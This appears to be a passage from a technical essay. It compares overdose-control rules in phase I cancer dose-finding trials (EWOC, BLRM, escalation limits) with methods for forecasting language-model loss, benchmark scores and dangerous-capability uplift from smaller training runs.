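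Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, reports one simulated trial patient by patient. It was modelled on a real trial of 5-FU, with a permitted range of 140 to 425 mg per square metre, a target of one third and α at 0.25. The second patient received 140 + 0.25 × 285, or about 211 mg. The next four received 243, 261, 276 and 290 mg, all without a DLT. The increases shrank from 51% for the first to 5% for the fifth, partly because the prior rules out any MTD above 425 mg. A trial with this prior will never reach the true MTD if it is above that limit. Tighiouart, Rogatko and Babb proposed priors with no upper limit on the MTD to deal with this.

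The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the true MTD in such a trial were 165 mg, with a 25% risk of a DLT at the lowest dose. The second patient would still receive 211 mg, where the risk would be about 51% on the same logistic curve. The investigators would have kept to their 25% limit but relied on a misleading prior. Tighiouart and Rogatko concede that the protection depends on the quality of the posterior.

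The Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia used EWOC in 1999 to test R115777, a drug that blocks the enzyme farnesyltransferase, in patients with advanced incurable cancer. The permitted doses ran from 60 to 600 mg per square metre, the target toxicity rate was one third, and the prior was flat. The investigators started with α at 0.3 to balance the drug's possible benefit against its side effects, and raised it in small increments to 0.5. After 33 patients, the recommended dose was 328 mg, the median of the posterior. The 95% interval for the MTD ran from about 160 to 536 mg, a width of 376 mg, compared with the 513 mg it would have been before the first patient.

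### A limit on each step

The feasibility bound applies to each choice of dose. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) describes α as the share of patients whom investigators should expect to treat above the MTD over a whole trial. In a trial of 30 patients with α at 0.25, that is about seven of the 29 who come after the first. This figure is an average over the values of γ that the prior allows, so more patients will receive overdoses if the true MTD is near the bottom of the range.

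The chance that at least one patient gets an overdose is therefore usually well above α, but it can't exceed the sum of the limits on all the steps. A team that wanted no more than a 25% chance of any overdose in five steps could hold each step to 5%. This would be stricter than necessary, because if the MTD is low, several successive doses can be overdoses, and adding up the limits counts that possibility once for each dose.

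In Wheeler's simulated trial, the true MTD was 300 mg, and nine of the 40 patients received more than that, up to 336 mg. Then a run of DLTs lowered the dose, and the last patient received 214 mg. Each of those doses met the 25% limit when the simulated investigators chose it.

Many patients given a dose above the MTD have no DLT, and some given a dose below it do. Investigators also choose α separately from the target toxicity level, so an α of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of patients will have DLTs.

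### Raising the limit during a trial

Other investigators, like those in the R115777 trial, have raised α as their trials went on. The usual argument is that uncertainty about the MTD is greatest at the start, when a low α protects patients from doses far above it, and that investigators can raise α as data accumulate.

The loss function doesn't support this argument. As the posterior narrows, its 0.3-quantile moves closer to the median even if α is fixed. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 means that the loss function penalizes an overdose the same as an underdose, instead of 2.3 times as much, yet an overdose is no less harmful to the thirtieth patient than to the second. A better reason to raise α is practical. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) reports a concern of Berry and colleagues that if α stays low,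 the final estimate of the MTD may be much higher than any dose patients have received. Chu, Lin and Shih also found in simulations that EWOC identified the MTD more often with a rising α than with a fixed one, and about as often as a modified CRM. Both forms of EWOC gave fewer patients doses above the MTD than the CRM did.

But a rising α can break Faries's rule against raising the dose right after a DLT. In 2005, Cheung used the term **coherence** for designs that always follow this rule and also never lower the dose right after a patient has no DLT. Tighiouart and Rogatko prove that EWOC with a fixed α is coherent. A DLT is more probable if the MTD is low, so after a DLT, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards low values of γ, and every quantile of the posterior falls or stays the same. If the investigators raise α at the same time, the next dose is a higher quantile of a lower distribution,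 and it may be higher than the last dose.

Wheeler proved that a large enough rise in α after a DLT will raise the dose, provided that the posterior still leaves some chance that the MTD is higher than the dose just given. In his simulated trial, the eleventh patient had a DLT at 336 mg, and with α fixed at 0.25, the next patient received 320 mg. Raising α to 0.34 would have given that next patient more than 336 mg. By the twenty-fourth patient, an increase to 0.30 would have been enough, because each new result then moved the posterior less. When Wheeler gave the simulated trials strong priors, α had to rise only to about 0.30 on average by the tenth patient. Real trials have raised α by 0.05 at a time. Mistakenly raising the dose after a DLT also produces a larger increase if the trial has only a few doses to choose from. With six evenly spaced doses across this range, the smallest increase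 is 57 mg.

Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander's remedy is to let α rise only when a patient has no DLT. Their formula is

α for the next patient = α₀ + (0.5 − α₀) × *m*/*S*, up to a maximum of 0.5,

where α₀ is the starting value, *m* is the number of patients after the first who had no DLT, and *S* is the number of such patients needed to reach 0.5. For a trial of 40 patients with a target of one third, they set *S* at about 12.7, so that α would reach 0.5 about halfway through on average. Starting from 0.25, each patient without a DLT raises α by about 0.02. In simulations, this design found the MTD more reliably than EWOC with a fixed α in most scenarios, and it never raised the dose after a DLT.

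### The 25% rule in current trials

Drug companies now often apply overdose control through the **Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM)**, which Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer (2008) introduced in *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials*. Brock, in *Two-parameter logistic model for dose-finding by Neuenschwander, Branson & Gsponer*, sets out the formula. With different letters, to keep α for the feasibility bound, it is

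ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *u* + eᵛ ln(*x*/*d*),

where *p* is the DLT risk at dose *x*, and *d* is a reference dose that the statistician picks. At the reference dose the last term is zero, so *u* alone determines the risk there. The slope is eᵛ, which is always positive, so the risk always rises with the dose. The formula contains the actual amount of drug, and there is no skeleton.

Neuenschwander and colleagues re-analysed an unfinished trial with 15 doses from 1 to 250 and a target DLT rate of 30%. Fifteen patients had received doses of 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 without a DLT. The investigators then skipped two doses and went to 25, and both patients at that dose had DLTs.

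A curve with only one parameter fits such data poorly. Suppose the logistic curve above had its slope fixed at 1. If the risk at dose 10 were 10%, the risk at dose 25 would be 22%, and two DLTs in two patients would have a 5% chance. To fit those DLTs, the curve has to rise everywhere, including at the doses where 15 patients had no DLTs. A curve with two parameters can become steeper instead. With a slope of 3.3, the risk is still 10% at dose 10 but about 70% at dose 25. According to Neuenschwander and colleagues, the BLRM avoided some of the difficulties the investigators had met with the CRM in the actual trial, and performed about as well as the CRM in simulations.

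Trials with this model commonly add a rule that excludes some doses. *Phase 1B/2 study of the HSP90 inhibitor AUY922 plus trastuzumab*, the report of a breast cancer trial, describes a typical one. The investigators excluded any dose with more than a 25% chance that its true DLT rate was 33% or higher. Because the risk rises with the dose, this is the EWOC limit with α at 0.25 and a target of 33%. The team based the prior behind this limit on data from the first trial of AUY922 in people.

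Burnett and colleagues describe a trial of ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, under the same rule. Nineteen patients received doses of 300 to 750 mg, and two had DLTs, one at 600 mg and one at 750 mg. The investigators named 750 mg as the MTD. The probability that its risk exceeded 33% was only 7.3%, far below the limit. No patient had received more than 750 mg, so the investigators had found a dose that was probably acceptable but had not established that it was the highest acceptable dose.

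More recent trials use the same approach. *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437* tested an antibody against breast, ovarian and endometrial cancers. The investigators gave new patients a dose only if its risk of overdosing was below 25%, and they considered the model's recommendations alongside laboratory results and other safety data. *BI 905711, a TRAILR2/CDH17 Bispecific Antibody, Alone or with Chemotherapy* reports a trial in which investigators used a BLRM with overdose control to raise the dose 240-fold, from 0.02 to 4.8 mg per kilogram, testing eight doses in 48 patients.

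### A missing variable

The trial of ABR-217620, also designed with EWOC, had a problem that α could not prevent. The drug carries a modified bacterial toxin to tumours, and some patients already have antibodies that may neutralise it. The investigators therefore measured each patient's antibody level and included it in the model, so the recommended dose differed between patients. The target was 20%.

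The trial began with lung cancer patients, and the investigators later amended the protocol to admit patients with kidney and pancreatic cancers, without adding cancer type to the model. Six of the 39 patients (15%) had DLTs. This overall rate was well below the target, but it looked acceptable because two errors offset each other. Four of the six patients with DLTs were among the 11 kidney cancer patients, a rate of 36%. Among the other 28 patients the rate was 7%, and Tighiouart and Rogatko conclude that these patients had received doses too low to be optimal.

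Tighiouart and Rogatko blame the omission of cancer type from the model. They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than their account suggests. When they added cancer type afterwards, the 95% interval for its effect ran from −4.6 to 0.6, which includes zero. The four DLTs in 11 patients could also be partly due to chance.

The overdose control in this trial was not very strict either. The investigators kept α at 0.25 for the first nine patients, then raised it by 0.05 for each new patient until it reached 0.5. The limits for the 38 patients after the first add up to 16.5, so under this design the investigators should have expected to treat more than 40% of patients above their MTD.

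Tighiouart, Rogatko and Xu simulated trials with two groups of patients. Ignoring a real difference between the groups led to more overdoses. Running a separate trial for each group avoided that but made the estimates less precise. Including a variable that did not matter did little harm, so a team unsure whether a variable matters should usually include it.

### EWOC against the CRM

EWOC's caution makes it somewhat less accurate. *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel phase I trial designs* compared several designs and found EWOC and the BLRM safe but "excessively conservative", with relatively poor accuracy in finding the MTD. In *Improvements to the Escalation with Overdose Control design*, Ji, Lewinger and colleagues (2019) judged the original EWOC impractical and proposed modified versions, but found that these still depended heavily on a correct prior. A restricted form of the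 CRM performed more steadily across a wider range of dose-toxicity curves, and they thought it might be the better general choice.

One cause of the inaccuracy is the use of a few fixed doses. If patients can receive any dose in a range, the EWOC dose can rise toward the MTD as the posterior narrows, and Zacks, Rogatko and Babb proved that it converges to the MTD under certain conditions. When the doses are fixed, one of them may be the MTD, with a true risk exactly at the target. The posterior probability that its risk is above the target will then average about one half, however many patients the trial treats, so a 25% limit will often exclude the MTD.

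*A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* reports simulations that fit this explanation. The BLRM rarely picked the right dose, especially when the lowest dose was the MTD, and its trials tended to stop early. The paper suggests the 25% rule as a possible cause. Investigators can reduce the problem by setting the overdose limit somewhat above the target risk, for example by aiming for a 25% risk while treating only risks over 33% as overdoses. Tighiouart and Rogatko instead let investigators give a fixed dose slightly above the calculated one, within a tolerance they set in advance.

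These results are consistent with Chu, Lin and Shih's finding that EWOC overdoses fewer patients. A design that counts an overdose as three times as bad as an underdose should stay below the MTD more often than one that targets it directly. Scoring both designs only by how often they pick the MTD treats the two errors as equally bad. The sensitivity to the prior is a more serious objection, because the prior has the most influence in the first few steps, when investigators most need protection.

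### The FDA's objection

Rogatko and colleagues recount that in June 2012 the FDA rejected the EWOC design of a proposed phase 1 trial of the drug OVI-117. The trial would have treated 30 patients, one at a time, at any dose between 130 and 3,500 mg per square metre, with α at 0.25 and a target of 33%. The FDA asked the sponsors to specify the dose at each level, and to treat at least three patients per level after the first moderate (grade 2) side effect that might be due to the drug. It told them never to more than double the dose, and to limit increases to 50% after the first moderate side effect. If a third or more of the patients at a level had DLTs, the sponsors were not to raise the dose "even if the model recommends it".

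The sponsors had to switch to accelerated titration, a faster variant of the 3+3 rule. It starts with one patient per dose and large dose increases, then changes to groups of three and smaller increases after the first moderate side effect.

Rogatko and colleagues thought the decision was unjustified, since the FDA had approved other EWOC trials with continuous doses and one patient per dose. They responded by simulating 1,000 trials of each design in each of nine scenarios. EWOC gave more patients a dose within 15% of the true MTD in every scenario, and its estimates were generally more accurate. Three versions of accelerated titration caused DLTs in nearly half of their patients when the MTD was low.

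Those three versions started at the true MTD in that scenario, so every increase was an overdose. The versions that started lower were mostly safe. Rogatko, one of the people testing EWOC, was also one of its inventors. Their main result is still plausible, because accelerated titration ends in the same 3+3 steps that do poorly elsewhere.

Average results over thousands of simulated trials don't address the FDA's complaint about single steps, though. With the flat prior that Rogatko and colleagues used in their simulations, the second patient in the OVI-117 trial would have received about 970 mg, seven and a half times the first patient's dose, based on one uneventful result at 130 mg. The FDA's conditions would have limited that patient to 260 mg. A sponsor could have kept EWOC and added the FDA's ceiling on increases, much as CRM trials add a no-skipping rule. The condition about a third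 of patients having DLTs would have restricted EWOC little. In the worked example, EWOC's choice after the second cohort satisfied that condition, while the CRM's did not.

*Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) describes a later version of EWOC that uses moderate side effects as well as DLTs, and raises the dose by less after a patient has a moderate side effect. This addresses part of the FDA's concern. The 2012 decision also applied to one protocol and was not a general policy against statistical models. Burnett and colleagues wrote in 2020 that regulators actively encouraged the sensible use of model-based designs in phase I trials.

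## Predicting loss and test scores from smaller training runs

The usual procedure for forecasting a large training run from smaller ones has four steps:

1. Train several small models with the same method and mix of data as the planned model, each with more compute than the last.
2. Measure each model's loss on text that was not in the training data.
3. Fit a curve to the losses.
4. Extend the curve to the compute of the planned run.

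A formula fitted in this way is called a **scaling law**. A common one is

*L* = *aC*⁻ᵇ + *c*,

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. The number *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss, *aC*⁻ᵇ, shrinks as compute grows, and *b* sets how fast. Like the BLRM, the formula needs no skeleton.

### A worked example

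Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and gets losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. (These numbers are invented.) The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80% as much. Under the formula, every further tenfold increase brings 80% of the previous improvement, so 10⁻ᵇ is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.097. All further improvements add up to 1.28, so *c* is 2.78 − 1.28 = 1.50.

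Suppose the third loss had been 2.79 instead of 2.78, perhaps because the program fed the model its text in a different order. The second improvement would then be 0.31, *b* would rise to 0.111, and *c* to 1.72.

| Training compute | Loss | Loss if the third run is 0.01 higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ (measured) | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0 |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 2.78 | 2.79 | 0.01 |
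| 10²² (forecast) | 2.52 | 2.55 | 0.03 |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 2.32 | 2.36 | 0.04 |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 2.16 | 2.22 | 0.06 |

An error of 0.01 in one measurement leads to an error of 0.06 in the forecast three orders of magnitude further out. The higher *b* and the higher *c* almost cancel out among the small models, so the two curves fit the data almost equally well. At larger scales they stop cancelling, and the gap between the forecasts eventually reaches 0.22, the difference between the two values of *c*.

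An error in *b* alone also causes a forecast error that grows with the distance extrapolated. Suppose the curve passes through the largest small run and has the right *c*, but its *b* is too high by 0.01. After a *k*-fold extrapolation, the forecast for the part of the loss above *c* is too low by a factor of *k*⁰·⁰¹, which is 2.3% for a tenfold extrapolation, 6.7% for a thousandfold and 8.8% for a ten-thousandfold. Developers reduce these errors by fitting more than three runs, but more runs don't help if the true curve has a different shape from the fitted one.

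### Two routes from compute to a test score

The **two-step route** starts from a forecast of the loss and adds a second curve that converts it into a downstream score. This curve is usually a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat at both ends:

accuracy = *g* + *h* ÷ (1 + exp(*k*(*L* − *L*₀))).

Here *g* is the score of a model that only guesses, *h* is the total possible improvement over that score, *L*₀ is the loss at which a model achieves half of that improvement, and *k* is the steepness of the curve.

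Suppose a test has four answer choices, so that *g* is 25% and *h* is 75%, and that *L*₀ is 2.3 and *k* is 5. The forecast losses of 2.16 and 2.22 for the largest model then give accuracies of about 75% and 70%, so the error of 0.01 in one small run shifts the forecast accuracy by about five percentage points. The error would matter much less for a model near the top of the sigmoid, where accuracy hardly changes with the loss.

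The example also assumes that the developer already knows the sigmoid. In practice the developer has to fit it to the small models' scores, which on this curve would be 25, 26 and 31%. Guessing accounts for almost all of those scores, and sigmoids that fit all three can give very different predictions for the large model.

The **direct route** skips the loss and fits the score to compute. One version is

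−ln(*Q*) = *A* ÷ *C*ᵅ,

where *Q* is the accuracy, and *A* and α are numbers to fit. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln(*Q*) by the same fraction. If accuracy rises from 14% to 25% with ten times the compute, −ln(*Q*) falls from 1.97 to 1.39, or to about 70% of its previous value. Two more tenfold increases would bring the accuracy to 38% and then 50%. For multiple-choice tests, the forecaster first rescales the score so that guessing counts as zero.

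### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts that extrapolate across an unusually large range of compute. OpenAI fitted the formula *L* = *aC*⁻ᵇ + *c* to models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results from the run. The report states that the prediction had "high accuracy" but gives no error figure in the text.

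OpenAI also directly forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula resembles the one above, except that it averages the logarithm of the pass rate over the problems instead of taking the logarithm of the average. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report describes the predictions for the third-easiest group as very accurate. Predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

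OpenAI fitted its formula only to problems that every model in the series had solved at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard to measure. The method therefore does not cover tasks that small models never complete, and the tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability may well be among them.

OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information available before it started. In the report, OpenAI says that accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety. It plans to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs begin and hopes this will become a common goal in the field. Forecasting before a run leaves time to prepare safeguards or choose a smaller run.

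Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that Meta's researchers first related training compute to the loss on the correct answers of a test, then used a sigmoid to turn that loss into accuracy. The test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* that this covered only one task, and that earlier forecasts of this kind had used small models that took at least 5% of the large model's compute.

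### Model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues wanted to forecast scores on individual tasks with less compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. They used the ladder to forecast the scores of two much larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute for the two large models. Its largest run used about 1/80 of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1/200 of the compute for the 13-billion-parameter model.

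Their first step used a formula with two inputs instead of one:

*L* = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and the other letters are numbers to fit. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be best for its loss, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Two models can then have the same training compute and different losses, and a formula that contains only compute can't tell them apart.

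The loss in this formula is measured on the correct answers to the test, not on general text. For the second step, the researchers fitted a sigmoid to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, most of them from copies of the small models saved partway through training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, to keep the curve sensible on tasks where the small models did badly.

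On four of the eight tasks, the forecasts for both large models were within two percentage points of the true scores. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were off by about 1% of the true score on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, but were about 17% too low on ARC-Challenge, the task Meta had chosen for Llama 3.

Using the loss on ordinary web text instead cut the forecast error on ARC-Challenge for the 7-billion-parameter model from 17% to 1.4%, but raised the forecast error on MMLU for the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.7% to 5%. A developer who has to pick one kind of loss before the large run can't check which works better. But the developer can get a partial warning by measuring how much a small model's loss on a task fluctuates late in its training, since Bhagia and colleagues found that forecasts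 tended to be worse for tasks where it fluctuated more.

### Is the direct route better?

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that the two-step route is needlessly inaccurate because an error in the first step carries into the second. They did 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They fitted the direct formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

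| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Average error relative to the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple formula | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct, with one break in the curve | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-step, sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

A break is a point where the curve changes slope. A separate list of results by benchmark gives higher average errors for the simple formula, 2.0 points and 4.7%, and the main text doesn't explain the difference. By these higher figures, the simple formula is only slightly better than the one with a break (2.5 points and 5.0%). The largest error in points was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

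How well a curve fitted the small runs did not reliably predict how well it would extrapolate to larger ones. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step sigmoid fitted the small runs better than the direct curve with a break, but extrapolated worse.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite about the two routes. When they predicted accuracy in a single step from model size and data, their average error was more than 30 points. Differences between the studies could explain this. Krajewski and colleagues mainly kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed, and for the simple formula they left out runs that scored within five points of guessing. They also extrapolated less than tenfold, while Bhagia and colleagues went 80 and 200 times beyond their largest small run. The Apple results are good evidence for the direct route over short distances, but provide little evidence about whether it would still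 be better over long ones.

Forecasting a short distance ahead could be enough for a developer who scaled up in small steps, as dose-finders do. A fourfold increase, for instance, is well within the range that Krajewski and colleagues tested. But a rule like EWOC requires the probability that the next step goes too far, and they report average errors and acknowledge that they did not work out calibrated prediction intervals. They also caution that a forecast holds only for a given mix of data. When they trained models on general web text alone, math and programming scores stayed close to chance.

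### When small models score zero

Both methods work poorly if the small models score zero on a test, because those scores show no trend to extrapolate. Researchers have recently tried to get more information out of such models.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the test easier by giving models varying amounts of extra information about each problem, so that even small models get some answers right. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the method forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ to within three points of the actual 25.9%. The forecast from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error by only one point. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

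When the ordinary law's forecast is too low, the threshold compute γ looks higher than it is. A developer relying on that forecast would scale too far, just as a doctor who overestimates the MTD would give too high a dose.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, keep the same test but measure how well the model predicts each next word of an expert's written solution, instead of scoring the model's final answer. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict a good next step. The researchers computed ten such measurements, including how often the expert's next word was among the model's top guesses, and averaged each in eight ways, each weighting the words differently, to get 80 **proxy metrics** to choose from.

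In one experiment, they fitted curves relating the scores of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to its proxy metrics over the first 80,000 training steps. They then tested the curves at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on the ordinary loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute.

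This result is less impressive than it sounds. Both ends of the 18-fold range lie within one training run, so the experiment didn't test whether small models can predict a large one. On five of the ten benchmarks, at least one of the older methods did better than the proxy. On ARC-Easy, for example, the proxy was off by 4.9 points and the ordinary loss by 0.1. The proxy's advantage came from avoiding the errors of around ten points that the other methods made on some tasks. A forecaster at step 80,000 would also have to predict the proxy's later value, which Patel and colleagues tested separately over a roughly fourfold range of compute. To use the method on a dangerous ability, someone would have to write expert solutions to dangerous problems.

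*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) instead tests whether language models can forecast a training run from the settings, code and curves of whatever earlier runs exist. Such a forecaster might also suggest which small run to train next. Most of the test runs come from large, well-documented projects, so the results probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

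These forecasts all cover the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually then add a stage of **reinforcement learning**, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The compute used for this second stage is growing quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. A forecast that covers only the first stage can therefore miss much of what the finished model will be able to do.

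Khatri and colleagues use a sigmoid for this stage as well:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ).

*R* is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling *R* would approach with unlimited compute, *C*ₘ is the compute at which *R* is halfway between *R*₀ and *A*, and *B* is the steepness of the curve.

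The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). In the largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The results closely followed the extrapolated curve. They also did so for a larger model, where the researchers fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. The researchers measured success on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the collection used for training. When they repeated a run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by about two percentage points either way.

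These forecasts cover a factor of two to three and, like those of Patel and colleagues, extend a run that is already under way. They also depend on the details of the training method. With one early version of the method, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a forecast made before that small change would have been nine points too low.

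The ceiling is also hard to estimate early. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that it can't be determined reliably from runs that end before the curve flattens. For such runs, the paper uses a simpler formula in which the score rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. An invented example shows how long the two formulas can look alike. It compares a sigmoid with *R*₀ at 30%, *A* at 70% and *B* at 1 to a constant-gain curve with the same height and slope at the midpoint.

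| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Sigmoid | Constant gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 66% | 73% |
| 100 | 70% | 96% |

An experiment that doubled the compute could hardly distinguish the two curves, yet at a hundred times the compute they are 26 points apart.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas on real runs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the constant-gain curve, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Neither formula was right for both runs, and there was no way to tell from the early data which one to use.

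Forecasts for abilities that the training had not targeted held up well in mathematics but were much less reliable in programming and planning. This weakens the case for using such curves to forecast dangerous abilities, which developers would usually not train for directly.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) is more sceptical still and argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning tasks. In reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary training, the model learns from its own attempts, so its training data change as it improves.

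### Distances, errors and tasks

| Forecast | Size of extrapolation | Error | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | about 10,000 times | "high accuracy", no figure | predicting computer code |
| OpenAI, direct | about 1,000 times | "very accurate" on one group of problems, no figure | Python programming |
| Bhagia and colleagues, two-step | about 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average | knowledge, science and common sense, multiple choice |
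| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | up to 6.7 times | 1.5 or 2.0 points on average | knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | 1,000 times | under 3 points | school mathematics |
| Patel and colleagues, proxy metrics | 18 times, within one run | 2.4 points on average | knowledge and common sense, multiple choice |
| Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 2 to 3 times, within one run | close match; fitted ceiling varies by 2 points either way | mathematics |
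| Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning | nearly 2 times, within one run | small for mathematics, larger elsewhere | mathematics, programming, planning |

The errors are not directly comparable because each team chose its own tasks, which differ in difficulty. The longest extrapolations also come with the least detail about their errors.

None of these tasks directly measures a dangerous ability. Programming comes closest, since cyberattacks require it, but short Python exercises are very different from breaking into a defended network. No task in the table resembles helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer who wants to estimate γ would therefore also need a way to relate ordinary test scores to the danger itself.

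*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes one. It would use existing experiments that measure **uplift**, or how much an AI model improves people's ability to do something harmful. Such experiments can take months, too slow to repeat for every new model. The proposal is to fit a formula to the results for older models,

uplift ≈ β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …,

and then apply it to the scores of new ones. The tests that predict help with biological weapons need not be the ones that predict help with cyberattacks, so each danger would have its own formula. The paper calls this an initial step. A developer could put forecast scores into the formula before a training run, but the errors in those scores would carry over into the estimate of uplift, just as errors in the loss carry over into accuracy on the two-step route.

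## Where capability forecasts fail

Most of the successful forecasts so far were for tasks on which small models already did better than guessing, and they depended on the trend among those models continuing in larger ones. For some abilities, small models do no better than guessing, and for others the trend changes as models grow. Dangerous abilities may well be among these exceptions.

### Scores near zero

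Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability **emergent** if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores cannot predict such an ability, because those scores are at zero or chance level and show no upward trend. Doctors have the same problem at low doses. In the trial that Neuenschwander and colleagues re-analysed, no patient had a dose-limiting toxicity at doses up to 10, but both patients at dose 25 had one.

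Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-word answer only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right with probability *q*, independently, gets credit with probability *q*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all ten right |
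|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The model improves steadily, but its test score stays below 3% through the first half of the table and then rises sharply. A forecaster who had recorded the model's chance of getting each word right would have anticipated the improvement.

Changing how a test is scored does not remove every jump in performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer's own finding that 8% of the most jump-prone datasets in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, still showed jumps after the scoring changed.

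A forecaster can also keep the pass-or-fail scoring and give the model more attempts at each problem. A model that solves a typical problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 2% chance of solving anything if it tries each of 200 problems once. With 100,000 attempts it would succeed about ten times, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used repeated attempts to fit smooth curves to tasks that had seemed emergent. But it fitted those curves after the fact and did not use them to predict new results. The predictions it did make did not extend to models with 10 billion or more parameters.

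Krajewski and colleagues put the number of attempts into the scaling law itself. If *Q* is the share of programming problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, their formula is

ln(−ln *Q*) = ln *A* + α ln *C* + β ln *k* + δ ln *C* ln *k*,

where *C* is the training compute and the other letters are numbers to fit. The last term allows extra attempts to help large models more than small ones. They fitted the formula to runs below 6 × 10²¹ operations and at most 32 attempts, and it predicted the results outside those limits with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

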